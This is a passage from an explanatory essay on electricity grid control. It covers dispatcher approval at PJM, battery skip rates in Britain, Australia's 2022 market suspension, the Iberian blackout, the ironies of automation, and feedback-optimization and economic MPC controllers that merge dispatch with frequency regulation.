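So dispatchers still decide whether to approve a solution, but they have much less freedom over when. They used to approve a solution when they were satisfied with it. Now they approve one every five minutes unless they have a reason not to, which makes 144 approvals over a twelve-hour shift. According to Shah (2024), in *Education*, they have about two minutes to review each solution, after a minute and a half of computing. They still enter the load biases and can choose among several solutions.

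Shah also shows why a plausible solution can be wrong. Suppose a power line is overloaded, and more output from a solar farm would relieve it. The farm is producing 50 MW, all that the sunlight allows, but its owner has left the declared maximum at 100 MW and has not entered a ramp rate. The software then assumes a rate of 9,999, which in effect means the farm can jump to any output at once. It orders 100 MW and treats the overload as solved. The extra 50 MW never arrives, so the line stays overloaded and a dispatcher has to adjust another plant by hand. Wind and solar farms have made such cases more common, so even with faster dispatch, some of the manual work at PJM now consists of correcting for the optimizer's false assumptions.

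### Instructions in Great Britain

British generators and suppliers plan their own output and consumption, and the control room corrects any remaining imbalance. It does this mainly through the Balancing Mechanism, a market where companies name a price for producing more or less than planned. Engineers at the system operator, NESO, accept some of these offers and instruct the companies to change their output accordingly.

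For many years, control room engineers instructed one unit at a time. An engineer who needed 300 MW could call one large gas plant or six batteries of 50 MW each. The batteries might be cheaper, but the engineer had to send and track six instructions. Engineers also could not see how much energy a battery had left. They relied on battery operators to declare only as much power as their batteries could sustain for 15 minutes, so they kept battery instructions short, while a gas plant could run for hours.

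Battery owners complained that the control room was passing over their batteries. *Balancing Mechanism Skip Rates* (Hinton and Whittaker, 2023) argued that batteries were often the cheapest source available but still were not chosen. The paper was written for a battery software company that had contributed to an industry letter on the subject. In September 2023, the operator hired the consultancy LCP Delta. Its *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that some of the apparently uneconomic choices met other needs of the system, but many had no explanation in the published data.

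In December 2023 the operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform. The engineer now specifies how much power the system needs, and the platform's bulk-dispatch software selects a group of small units and batteries and prepares their instructions to be sent together. In March 2024 the operator also extended the 15-minute limit to 30 minutes, according to Modo Energy (2025), a firm that analyses battery markets. The engineer still decides how much to buy and when, but the software does most of the choosing among small units.

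A skip, in the definition of NESO's *Skip rates*, occurs when the control room accepts an offer at a higher price than an alternative it could have used. The skip rate measures how much of the cheaper energy it passes over. In its simplest form,

skip rate = cheaper energy passed over / energy the cheapest choice would have used

Suppose the system needs 100 MW for an hour. Batteries offer 60 MW at £90 per MWh, and a gas plant offers 100 MW at £110. The cheapest choice is to use all 60 MW from the batteries and 40 MW from the gas plant. If the engineer takes all 100 MW from the gas plant, the batteries' skip rate is 100% and the hour costs £1,200 more than necessary. If the engineer takes 30 MW from the batteries and the rest from the gas plant, the skip rate is 50% and the extra cost is £600.

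The control room has improved a good deal by this kind of measure. The figures below come from Modo Energy's *Skip rates* (2024), NESO's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* and ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026).

| What the rate covers | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries (Modo Energy) | 90% in December 2023 | 76% in August 2024 |
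| Batteries, actions flagged as serving the network (Modo Energy) | 97% in December 2023 | 91% in August 2024 |
| Headline rate (NESO) | 43% in January 2025 | 32% in December 2025 |
| Batteries (ESS News) | 49% in first half of 2025 | 38% in first half of 2026 |
| Pumped storage (ESS News) | 59% in first half of 2025 | 49% in first half of 2026 |

The rows are not one continuous series because NESO developed a new method that removes explainable skips in stages. Some of the apparent fall between the summer of 2024 and early 2025 may therefore come from the change in definition, but each row also shows a fall on its own. NESO also reports that the volume of energy it calls from batteries has risen by over 1,000% since the platform began, though the battery fleet grew quickly over the same period.

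Battery owners' income has not risen to match. According to Modo Energy, they offered more than twice as much energy in the summer of 2026 as a year earlier, but NESO's control room accepted almost exactly the same amount, so the share accepted roughly halved. The skip rate can fall at the same time, because declining an expensive offer does not count as a skip. A lower skip rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a battery will run.

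Some skips are unavoidable. A battery may sit behind a congested line, hold too little energy or be unable to deliver in time. The cheapest action now can also raise the day's total cost, for instance by emptying a battery that operators will need in the evening.

The hardest cases arise when a line is congested and the engineer needs a change at a particular place. In 2024, engineers still took such actions through older manual processes, which Modo Energy blamed for these actions' skip rate of over 90%. Batteries in northern Scotland were affected most. According to its *Answers to your questions*, NESO planned to add optimization behind network constraints in 2026. In March 2026 it agreed with the industry on a method for measuring these skips, but by summer it had not yet published the data.

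After a second open letter in 2024, NESO promised better software and more people. Its action plan included a team of additional dispatch engineers, whom NESO expected to have working around the clock by spring 2025. This suggests that software was not simply replacing operators. The older systems still needed people to run them, and cheaper dispatch of many small units took more attention than the existing staff could give.

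### Australia suspends its market

PJM's dispatchers and NESO's engineers use their judgement all day, but a power to take over from the market can go unused for years. Australia's market operator, AEMO, had never suspended its market in every region until June 2022.

Coal and gas had become very expensive that autumn, and many coal plants were out of service. As a safeguard, the market replaces the usual maximum price with a fixed cap if the five-minute prices of the past seven days add up to more than a set threshold. The threshold was A$1,359,100 at the time, an average of A$674 per MWh over the 2,016 intervals in seven days. The fixed cap was A$300 per MWh, unchanged since 2008.

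Queensland crossed the threshold on 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed the next day. By then gas in Victoria cost A$40 per gigajoule, a price that was also capped. A gas plant that burns 10 gigajoules for each megawatt-hour had to spend A$400 on fuel to earn at most A$300. Owners could later claim compensation for their losses, but many withdrew their capacity from the market. The dispatch computer could schedule only the capacity still on offer, and AEMO's forecasts began to show that demand would exceed it.

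AEMO's staff then used their legal power to direct plants to run. On 14 June they directed about 5,000 MW. The next day, Daniel Westerman, AEMO's chief executive, said AEMO could no longer operate the market reliably this way, and it suspended the market in all regions at 2:05 p.m.

The dispatch computer kept running during the suspension. Companies still submitted offers, and AEMO still sent targets, issuing directions where needed. But the price now came from a schedule based on recent weeks, with rules for compensating plants whose costs were higher. AEMO could also see more clearly which plants would be available.

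Staff restored the market in steps. At 4 a.m. on 23 June they let it set prices again, while the suspension formally continued. They watched it for more than a day and lifted the suspension at 2 p.m. on 24 June. That December the AEMC doubled the fixed cap to A$600.

People had caused much of the problem by setting a price limit in the rules and not adjusting it to fuel costs. Other people then had to deal with the result plant by plant, and they kept the power on. But manual direction worked as a stopgap for only a couple of days before AEMO concluded that it needed to change the rules the machine was running under.

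### Half an hour in Spain, then 27 seconds

People in control rooms had far less time during the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed an expert panel to investigate it. The panel's factual report of October 2025 reconstructs the event from measurements across the continent.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage twice swung back and forth for a few minutes, starting at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France responded both times. They reduced Spanish exports to France, connected more lines inside Spain, and switched a direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power, and the swings died down.

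These measures also raised the voltage. A high-voltage line behaves partly like a capacitor, which raises voltage, while the current flowing through the line lowers it. If operators spread the same power over more lines, or send less power, each line carries less current and voltage rises. The operators had solved the immediate problem but left less margin against excessive voltage. Voltages on Spain's main grid nevertheless stayed below the 435 kV operating limit until the failures began.

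| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | More plants disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids have collapsed |

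Each plant that disconnected had been helping to hold voltage down or loading the lines, so voltage rose further and tripped the next plant. The sequence took 27 seconds. Automatic relays cut demand as frequency fell, but this could not stop the collapse, and reducing the load on the lines does not lower a voltage that is already too high.

No operator could have diagnosed this and responded in 27 seconds, but earlier decisions had a better chance of preventing it. The Spanish government's committee reported in June 2025 that a conventional plant in the south, scheduled to help control voltage, had become unavailable the evening before the failure and that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had not replaced it. After the second set of swings, the control room called for another gas plant, which would have needed more than an hour to start. Red Eléctrica disputed the criticism and pointed to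 plants that had not controlled voltage as the rules required. On either account, the decisions that could have helped came hours or years before the failure.

Human operators again did most of the work of restoring the grid, starting up isolated sections and joining them together. Portugal's transmission grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

### When a power to intervene is real

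An operator can prevent a failure only by noticing it, deciding what to do and doing it faster than the failure develops. AEMO had days to act, while operators in Spain had half an hour to restore some margin before there was no time left to intervene.

Operators need accurate information as well as time to act, as the North American blackout of August 2003 showed. The joint US–Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. without its operators knowing. Over the next two hours, lines around Cleveland failed one after another. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand in the area before 4:05 p.m. could have prevented the blackout, which spread across eight states and Ontario within minutes. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the time to disconnect that demand, but they thought their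 system was sound.

The dispatchers in the 2016 case, by contrast, knew something was wrong but had no way to override the software.

These cases suggest that a rarely used power can still work, but that its existence on paper is weak evidence that it will. AEMO's power worked because its staff could see the shortage coming, had the legal right to direct plants, and dealt with owners who could comply within hours. It also helped that AEMO had directed individual plants in South Australia for years to keep that state's grid stable, so only the scale was new.

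### The tasks that automation leaves

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of readiness is hard to keep. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations they did not foresee. The operator is then responsible for the system's most difficult moments, even though the designers regarded the operator as its unreliable part.

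Automation also removes the practice that would prepare operators for the tasks it leaves to them. Someone who used to control a plant by hand knows how it responds, but that skill fades with disuse, and a successor who has only watched may never acquire it. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand. Monitoring is also hard to sustain, since even a motivated person can watch closely for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display.

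She also saw that when a computer is given a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, an operator cannot check the decision by repeating it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. PJM's dispatchers do this when they look for strange prices and improbable totals. Their 144 approvals a shift keep them engaged with the system, which answers part of her concern. But approving good solutions gives them practice in recognising normal conditions and does not teach them to run the grid when the software has failed.

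Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly take manual control where that is safe and train on simulators where it is not, but warned that simulators can't reproduce failures nobody has imagined. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for operators to receive at least five days a year of emergency training and drills using realistic simulations. According to Carroll's affidavit, PJM trains its dispatchers in a simulator before it changes any real-time tool and, when possible, runs the new software alongside the old.

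These facts show how much training operators get, not how well they would perform. Aviation has better evidence on performance. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off to varying degrees. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. The study is small, and control rooms differ from cockpits, but the skills that had decayed are the ones a grid operator would need most in an unfamiliar emergency.

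If Bainbridge is right, operators of the most reliable systems need the most training, because they get the least experience of failure. That is awkward for an organisation that automates partly to save on staff, which may be why training is easy to neglect until something goes wrong.

### AI advice in the control room

Dispatch has used some machine learning for years. PJM routinely forecasts short-term demand with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from past data. The forecast extends six hours ahead and updates every five minutes, according to Baizman. The network supplies only the forecast. Dispatchers adjust it through the load bias, a conventional optimizer calculates the targets, and dispatchers approve the result. Britain's bulk-dispatch software is also an optimizer that follows a stated objective, not a system that has learned how to run a grid.

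Advice from newer AI systems is at an earlier stage. In July 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that California's grid operator would pilot Genie, a generative-AI program from the software company OATI. Genie would first read reports of planned and unplanned equipment outages, which engineers had been searching by hand, and pick out what mattered for operations. Its errors could still mislead an operator, but it would not send instructions to plants.

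Researchers have gone further in simulation. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents reroute power on a simulated grid to prevent overloads. Switching a line or splitting a substation can relieve congestion at almost no cost, but there are too many combinations for a person to try all of them. Success on a simulated grid does not show that an agent can cope with bad measurements or unresponsive equipment, the conditions in which dispatchers most often have to step in.

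One of the later competitions tested whether an agent could recognize when it needed help. The agent had to raise an alarm before a situation became too difficult for it to handle, and indicate which part of the grid was in trouble. It could not raise alarms constantly, because each one used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention. Late alarms scored few points because a person would have had no time to act.

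## Combining frequency regulation and dispatch in one controller

A PJM dispatcher can approve a set of targets because economic dispatch is a separate calculation that finishes before any plant acts on the result. AGC then corrects the remaining imbalance every few seconds, regardless of cost. Some control engineers propose a single controller that restores the frequency and searches for the cheapest outputs at the same time, which would leave no finished solution for anyone to approve.

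Their method is feedback optimization, in which a controller moves a running system towards its least-cost operating point, using live measurements in place of part of the system model.

### The problem that AGC already solves

Conventional AGC divides the total correction among plants by fixed shares, called participation factors. If an area is 60 MW short and two plants have equal shares, each ends up producing 30 MW more. Dall'Anese and colleagues show that this rule solves an optimization problem, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The problem is to find the corrections z that minimise

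Σ z_i² / (2α_i)

while bringing the ACE to zero, where α_i is the share of plant i. The formula treats z_i/α_i as the marginal cost of using plant i. The total is lowest when these marginal costs are equal, so each correction is proportional to the plant's share, just as in AGC.

Dual ascent, a standard way to solve such a problem, puts a price on the imbalance. Each plant responds to the price, and the algorithm adjusts it until the imbalance is gone. In AGC, the accumulated correction η acts as this price. The control centre can measure the ACE on the real grid, so it doesn't have to calculate the imbalance. When there are several areas, each minimises its own cost, but its ACE also depends on its neighbours' actions, so the areas reach the equilibrium of a game rather than a common optimum.

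This problem's weakness is that its costs are fictitious. Suppose plant A's marginal cost is $20 per MWh plus 10 cents for every megawatt it produces, and plant B's is $20 plus 20 cents. The cheapest way to meet 300 MW of demand is to produce 200 MW at A and 100 MW at B, which gives both plants a marginal cost of $40 per MWh. If demand then rises by 60 MW and AGC splits the increase equally, the plants produce 230 MW and 130 MW. This costs $15 an hour more than the cheapest split, 240 MW and 120 MW.

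With shares of two thirds and one third, AGC would have reached the best split on its own. *Achieving Economic Operation and Secondary Frequency Regulation Simultaneously Through Feedback Control* (2015) derived this kind of result for a grid with two areas, by choosing each generator's control settings from its cost function. But even well-chosen shares can give the wrong split once a line reaches its limit. If the line that carries A's power can take only 220 MW, A should add 20 MW and B 40 MW, so the right shares become one third and two thirds. Another level of demand would require different shares.

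### Updating output and prices together

Feedback optimization replaces the fixed shares with the plants' actual marginal costs and adds a price for each congested line. In the two-plant example, the controller repeats three updates:

- It raises a plant's output if the balance price exceeds the plant's marginal cost plus any congestion price the plant has to pay, and lowers the output if the balance price is below that sum. The output always stays within the plant's operating range.
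- It raises the balance price while the ACE is negative, meaning the area has too little power, and lowers it while the ACE is positive.
- It raises a line's congestion price while the measured flow is above the limit and lowers it while the flow is below, but never to less than zero.

The second update is the old AGC loop. The table shows all three updates after the 60 MW rise in demand, with a limit of 220 MW on A's line. We assume each update adds 5 cents to the balance price for every missing megawatt and 10 cents to the congestion price for every megawatt above the limit. To keep the example short, we also assume the plants adjust fully to the new prices before the next update.

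| Update | Balance price | Congestion price | Output of A | Output of B | Power still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | $0 | 200 MW | 100 MW | 60 MW |
| 1 | $43.00 | $0 | 230 MW | 115 MW | 15 MW |
| 2 | $43.75 | $1.00 | 228 MW | 119 MW | 14 MW |
| 5 | $45.46 | $2.98 | 225 MW | 127 MW | 8 MW |
| 10 | $46.92 | $4.72 | 222 MW | 135 MW | 3 MW |
| 20 | $47.80 | $5.77 | 220 MW | 139 MW | 1 MW |
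| Final state | $48.00 | $6.00 | 220 MW | 140 MW | 0 MW |

At the end, B earns $48, its marginal cost. A's balance price is also $48, but A pays $6 to use the full line, which leaves $42, its marginal cost. The controller reached this split without a demand forecast. On a real network, where power from one plant spreads over many lines, the controller also needs sensitivities, which measure how much an extra megawatt from each plant adds to the flow on each line.

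Dall'Anese and colleagues add an update for the power that areas exchange. If one area's balance price is higher than its neighbour's, the controller schedules more power to flow into that area until the prices are equal or the exchange reaches a limit. Neighbouring areas have to send each other their balance prices, and sometimes further signals about lines that both affect.

This merges AGC with dispatch but not with primary control. The combined controller must still be slower than the governors and inverters below it, for the same reason AGC must. *Stability and Performance of Online Feedback Optimization for Distribution Grid Flexibility* (2025) makes the same assumption for local grids.

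### One simulated hour

Dall'Anese and colleagues tested the merged controller on a modified version of the standard 39-node test grid, with three areas, seven conventional generators, eight inverter-based plants and three AI data centres whose demand changed rapidly. For comparison, they ran the same hour of demand under primary control, AGC and a forecast-based economic dispatch every 15 minutes.

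| | Conventional layers | Merged controller |
|---|---|---|
| Typical frequency deviation (root mean square) | 144 mHz | 93 mHz |
| Typical ACE (root mean square) | 66 MW | 53 MW |
| Cost above the best possible result | $289 | $90 |

The "best possible result" is what an operator would achieve if it knew all future demand. The conventional system drifted away from this result within each 15-minute interval, and the next dispatch closed only part of the gap.

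Dall'Anese and colleagues attribute the merged controller's improvement to its continuous optimization of all the plants. The conventional system adjusted only its conventional generators, around targets that could be 15 minutes old. Reaction speed does not explain the difference, since both systems had a time constant of 21 seconds, which is quick for AGC.

Two differences besides the merger could account for part of the gain. Many markets already dispatch every five minutes instead of every 15, and inverter-based plants could also take part in ordinary AGC, as Dall'Anese and colleagues describe. A conventional system with both improvements would be a stronger baseline for the comparison.

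The absolute numbers are also hard to transfer to a real grid. A typical deviation of 144 mHz is close to the limit of Australia's normal range, so the data centres were putting this small grid under unusual strain. If the modified test grid serves roughly 6,000 MW, as the standard version does, the $199 saved comes to about 3 cents per MWh, and the steadier frequency may be worth more than that.

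### Running at the limit

In the two-plant example, the line was overloaded from the first update until the prices settled, because the method starts the congestion price at zero and can raise it only after the measured flow has exceeded the limit. Even once the price is right, the cheapest solution uses the line's full capacity, so any further surge in demand can push the flow over the limit again.

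The conventional system also overloaded lines in the simulation, but its less economical dispatch often left some of their capacity unused. Dall'Anese and colleagues describe this unused capacity as a safety margin obtained "by accident". The merged controller's more economical dispatch removes that margin, so someone has to restore it deliberately by giving the controller a limit lower than the real one.

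| | Cost above the best possible result | Energy carried above the real limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional layers | $289 | 9.4 MWh |
| Merged, no margin | $90 | more than 9.4 MWh |
| Merged, 3% margin | $111 | 8.2 MWh |
| Merged, 10% margin | $171 | 4.2 MWh |

With a margin of 10%, the merged controller overloads lines less than half as much as the conventional system and still costs $118 less. Raising the margin from 3% to 10% costs $60 and avoids 4 MWh of overload, or $15 per megawatt-hour. Whether that is cheap depends on the size and duration of the overloads, which the total doesn't show. An overload of 4 MWh could be 4 MW for an hour, which a line might tolerate, or 240 MW for one minute, which might trip a relay.

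The merged controller did better on both cost and overloads in this hour, but only after people had chosen a margin. Neither tested margin eliminated overloads, and a different grid or a stormy day could require a much larger one.

### Estimating the disturbance

The second design by Dall'Anese and colleagues works within seconds, without waiting for primary control to settle. It estimates how much power is missing and commands inverters to supply that amount immediately, whereas AGC keeps adding corrections until the error is gone.

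The formula for falling frequency shows why this is possible. On a 50 Hz grid whose rotors store 100,000 MW·s of kinetic energy, an initial fall of 0.25 Hz per second means that 1,000 MW is missing. The actual controller uses an observer, a model that runs alongside the real grid. If the measured frequency differs from the model's prediction, the observer revises its estimate of the unknown change in demand until the two frequencies agree.

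If the model is exact, the error in this estimate shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the controller's commands to the inverters. AGC has to be slow so that it does not react too early to its own corrections, but the observer already accounts for the controller's commands, so engineers can make it as fast as the grid itself.

In the simulation, demand jumped by 250 MW. The controller estimated the shortfall from the frequency at a single node and divided it equally among five inverter-based plants. This quickly returned the frequency to normal. AGC still operates in this design. It corrects any remaining error over the following minutes and shifts the extra generation to large conventional plants.

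This speed requires detailed knowledge of the grid. AGC can work with a few rough numbers per area, but the observer needs the inertia, the governors' delays and settings, and how the network connects them. It also needs at least as many measurements as there are separate demand changes to estimate. A single frequency measurement is enough only if engineers can treat all demand in the area as if it were in one place.

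Suppose some plants have shut down since the model was last updated, so the rotors in the example really hold 80,000 MW·s. The same fall in frequency now means only 800 MW is missing, and a first order for 1,000 MW would be 200 MW too high. Later measurements can correct the estimate, but the stability proof covers only an exact model.

Dall'Anese and colleagues also compared their simplified model with a much more detailed simulation of the same 250 MW jump. Over the whole response, the frequency errors were 1.8% to 8.0% of the largest deviation, but after the first two seconds they were only 0.5% to 2.4%. The model is therefore least accurate in the first two seconds, when a fast controller would be most useful.

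### When separate layers lose nothing

Merging layers is worthwhile only if keeping them separate wastes something. Engineers have also debated whether it does in chemical plants. For power grids, Cai, Mallada and Wierman (2016) proved in *Distributed optimization decomposition for joint economic dispatch and frequency regulation* that separate calculations for dispatch and frequency regulation can be exactly as good as a single combined one.

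The analysis covers a single dispatch interval of about five minutes with two kinds of generator. Dispatch generators hold the same output throughout, while regulation generators can change theirs every few tens of seconds. Ideally, an operator would choose the outputs of both kinds together to minimise the expected cost across all the ways demand might develop.

Ordinary dispatch uses only demand at the start of the interval. Suppose demand is rising, so the price is $40 at the start but will average $43 over the interval. A plant that has to hold its output steady should produce until its last megawatt-hour costs $43, but ordinary dispatch stops at $40. Subtracting the expected difference, $3, from the plant's marginal cost in the dispatch calculation corrects this. With the right offset for every location, separate dispatch and regulation give the same result as the joint optimization.

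The theorem assumes the simplified "DC" model of power flow, which leaves out line losses and voltage. It also assumes that costs rise smoothly with output, and that regulation generators have capacity limits but no limit on how quickly they can change output. The operator must know the offsets, which depend on the probabilities of future demand, and the regulation layer must itself minimise cost within the line limits.

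Today's AGC does not meet the last condition. Cai and colleagues criticise participation factors because they may not reflect actual costs, and propose a regulation algorithm that sends each generator a signal that depends on its location. Their theorem therefore supports keeping two layers, but not in the form most grids use. Their regulation layer resembles the merged controller of Dall'Anese and colleagues, except that it leaves the dispatch generators out of the fast loop.

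The offset is also hard to estimate. Cai and colleagues tested their method on a standard 24-node grid over twenty 15-second periods. The best offset was not zero even when demand was as likely to rise as to fall, probably because the cheap hydroelectric plants that supplied most of the regulation had less than 30 MW to spare. A rise in demand could require turbines at $130 per MWh, while a fall of the same size saved much less. With steady or rising demand, overestimating the offset raised costs more than underestimating it. A bad estimate can also leave too little regulation capacity to cover demand, in which case the operator needs reserves.

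The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Holding a plant's output constant for five minutes is a disadvantage only if the plant could have changed its output in that time, as a battery can. The case for separate layers therefore weakens as batteries replace slower plants.

### From a test feeder to a Swiss grid

Feedback optimization already runs on real equipment, but for voltage, not frequency. *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on a small feeder in Denmark with a battery and two solar plants. The battery fed 10 kW into the far end of a long cable, which raised the voltage there above the chosen limit. Inverters can lower the voltage by adjusting their reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy.

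The researchers compared three methods. A local rule, in which each inverter responded only to its own voltage, made poor use of the inverters. A central dispatch based on a model of the grid broke the voltage limits because the model did not quite match the cables. Feedback optimization updated the inverters' targets every ten seconds and kept within the limits, using only voltage measurements and rough estimates of how the inverters affected voltage.

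A larger installation followed in northern Switzerland, where the distribution company AEW supplies about 100,000 people. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that went live there in December 2022 and manages 16 inverters in one part of the grid. Every minute, it reads the voltages and adjusts the inverters' reactive power, for which AEW pays penalties or earns rewards.

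At low output, some inverters supplied reactive power of the opposite sign to the controller's command, because older standards required accurate tracking only above 5% of rated power. A controller that measures the result can keep adjusting for such errors, which would have caused a dispatch program that assumed perfect tracking to miscalculate.

People still set the controller's objective. The tariff neither charges nor pays for reactive power within a certain range, so minimizing the tariff cost alone would not have moved the flow out of that range. The engineers added a small artificial slope to the cost function to push the flow towards the side where it earns money. Operators can also switch the controller off or choose settings by hand from a dashboard. If no measurements arrive for five minutes, the controller commands the inverters to stop exchanging reactive power.

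*Tuning and Testing an Online Feedback Optimization Controller* (2024) extends the method to active power, the kind that delivers energy, so that a local grid can supply a requested amount to the larger grid above it. But the extended method still leaves out frequency dynamics. Dall'Anese and colleagues' only evidence for the merged AGC and dispatch controller, and for the disturbance estimator, comes from simulations.

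### Changing a grid while it runs

A mistake on AEW's feeder could disturb the voltage in one part of a local grid, whereas a mistake in AGC can affect a continent. Dall'Anese and colleagues point out that engineers can never switch the large grid off and rebuild it. Every new controller has to work with the existing ones, and the grid has to stay stable at each stage of the transition. Changes also affect market rules, connection standards and protective relays, so the control system can change only in small steps.

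If one area adopted a merged controller while its neighbours kept AGC, the neighbours would have no balance prices to send, and the power exchange between them would have to stay on a fixed schedule. Dall'Anese and colleagues therefore also offer a more modest design, which keeps the market's dispatch and changes only how AGC divides its corrections. It finds the smallest departure from the dispatch targets that restores the ACE without overloading a line. Even for this design, they leave the exact conditions for stability as an open problem. Isolated microgrids could be used for testing, since a failure there would not spread.

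Payment is another obstacle, because dispatch also sets the prices plants are paid. In the two-plant example, the balance price passed through $43, $43.75 and $45.46 on its way to $48, while the area was short of power. Only the final price equals the cost of another megawatt. Dall'Anese and colleagues suggest calculating payments from the prices at equilibrium, but their article doesn't cover market design. Because demand always changes, a real controller would keep adjusting toward a moving equilibrium, and regulators would have to decide which prices to use for payment. Australia's market had dispatched plants every five minutes for almost 23 years before it also settled payments every five minutes.

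### What people would no longer decide

If dispatch ceased to be a separate step, several tasks in the control room would disappear, while others would become settings.

| Decision today | With a merged controller |
|---|---|
| Whether to approve each set of targets | Disappears, because outputs change every few seconds |
| How far to correct the demand forecast | Disappears from dispatch, which uses measurements instead |
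| Which plant to move when another misses its target | Mostly disappears, because prices keep changing until other plants respond |
| How much power neighbouring areas will exchange | Becomes an upper and a lower limit |
| How close to its limit a line may run | Becomes a safety margin |
| How strongly to react to an overload | Becomes the rate at which the congestion price rises |
| Which plants to start | Remains a separate decision |

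The design in the third row would solve the problem of PJM's solar farm, which the dispatch software relied on for 50 MW that never arrived. A merged controller would detect that the line was still overloaded and raise the congestion price until another plant relieved the overload, without a dispatcher's help.

Starting plants remains a separate task because feedback optimization looks for the best operating point under present conditions and does not plan ahead. For the same reason, it would not have saved battery charge for the morning of 28 January in Texas.

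If engineers fix the safety margin when they design the controller, dispatchers could lose more discretion than they do by losing approval. Today, a dispatcher who expects a storm or distrusts a measurement can run the grid more cautiously for an hour. With a fixed margin, engineers would have to choose in advance a level of caution that suits every hour. Leaving the margin adjustable would let dispatchers change a rule the controller follows before trouble starts, even without the approvals they lost.

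Operators would also find it harder to intervene. When PJM's dispatch software fails, AGC continues to balance the grid, whereas switching off a merged controller would stop both functions. An operator could freeze the plants at their latest outputs, but something would still have to follow changes in demand. The old AGC would have to remain ready to take over, along with people who know how to dispatch by hand.

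## Merging optimization and control in industrial plants

Few industrial plants use economic model predictive control, a method researchers developed to merge optimization and control. If faster computers were enough to merge layers of control, chemical plants should have been among the first to do it. Engineers can stop a chemical plant, rebuild its controls and restart it, which they can never do with a large grid. One company also usually owns the whole plant, so it doesn't have to settle payments between the parts.

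### From the production plan to the valve

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) describes a typical plant's stack of controllers, which resembles a grid's. Sigurd Skogestad, a chemical engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, is the best-known critic of merging the layers. The last column of the table follows his lecture slides *Decomposition and optimal operation*.

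| Layer | Typical interval | What it decides | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and scheduling | days to weeks | what to produce, and when | managers and process engineers |
| Real-time optimization | about an hour | the most profitable temperatures, flows and purities | operators or an optimization program |
| Supervisory control | minutes | how to move the plant to those targets | operators, simple control logic or model predictive control |
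| Regulatory control | seconds | how far to open each valve | local controllers, usually one per valve |

Real-time optimization minimises the plant's running cost,

cost = p_F·F + p_Q·Q − p_P·P

where F is the feed, Q the energy used, P the product, and each p a price. The program usually relies on a steady-state model, which describes the plant after everything has settled. It sends the resulting targets to the layer below.

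Many large refineries use model predictive control (MPC) for that layer. An MPC program predicts how the plant will respond over some period ahead and chooses the inputs u that minimise

Σ [ q·(y_k − y_target)² + r·(change in u_k)² ]

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises abrupt moves, with weights q and r that engineers choose. The program applies only the first move, takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

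This formula contains no prices. A product that is 0.1% too pure counts as much as one that is 0.1% too impure, although the first wastes a little energy and the second may be impossible to sell. The steady-state model above it leaves out anything the plant could store.

Suppose a cold store must stay between −22 and −18 °C, and electricity costs $50 per MWh this hour and $200 the next. A steady-state optimizer picks −18 °C at any price, because holding the warmest permitted temperature takes the least power. If that takes 100 kW, the two hours cost $5 and $20. A controller that plans ahead could run at 180 kW in the cheap hour, then drop to 30 kW in the expensive one and let the store warm up again. This uses 10 kWh more, because a colder store takes in more heat, but costs $15 instead of $25.

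### One problem without a target

Economic MPC replaces the two calculations with a single one. At every step it chooses the inputs that minimise

J_0 + J_1 + … + J_N

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k) and g(x_k, u_k, d_k) ≤ 0. Here J_k is the running cost in interval k, usually with a small penalty for abrupt moves. The function f is a model of how the plant's state x responds to the inputs u and to outside disturbances d, and g collects the limits on safety, quality and equipment. As in ordinary MPC, the program applies the first input and starts again with new measurements. But y_target has disappeared, and with it the list of targets that an operator could have read and rejected.

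Without a target, the formula doesn't require the plant to settle down. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023), an overview of the field, explains that the main aim is now a guaranteed level of economic performance rather than stability. If constant swings are cheaper than steady operation, the controller will keep the plant swinging.

Whether they are cheaper depends on the plant. Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of one step and ℓ* the cost of a step at the best steady state. Now suppose there is a bounded function λ such that every permitted step satisfies

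ℓ(x, u) − ℓ* ≥ λ(next x) − λ(x)

Over T steps, the right-hand sides add up to λ(x_T) − λ(x_0), because the intermediate terms cancel. This difference divided by T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so no way of running the plant can have a long-run average cost below ℓ*. We can think of λ as the value of the plant's stocks, such as stored cold or liquid in a tank. Running down a stock lowers today's cost by at most what the stock was worth.

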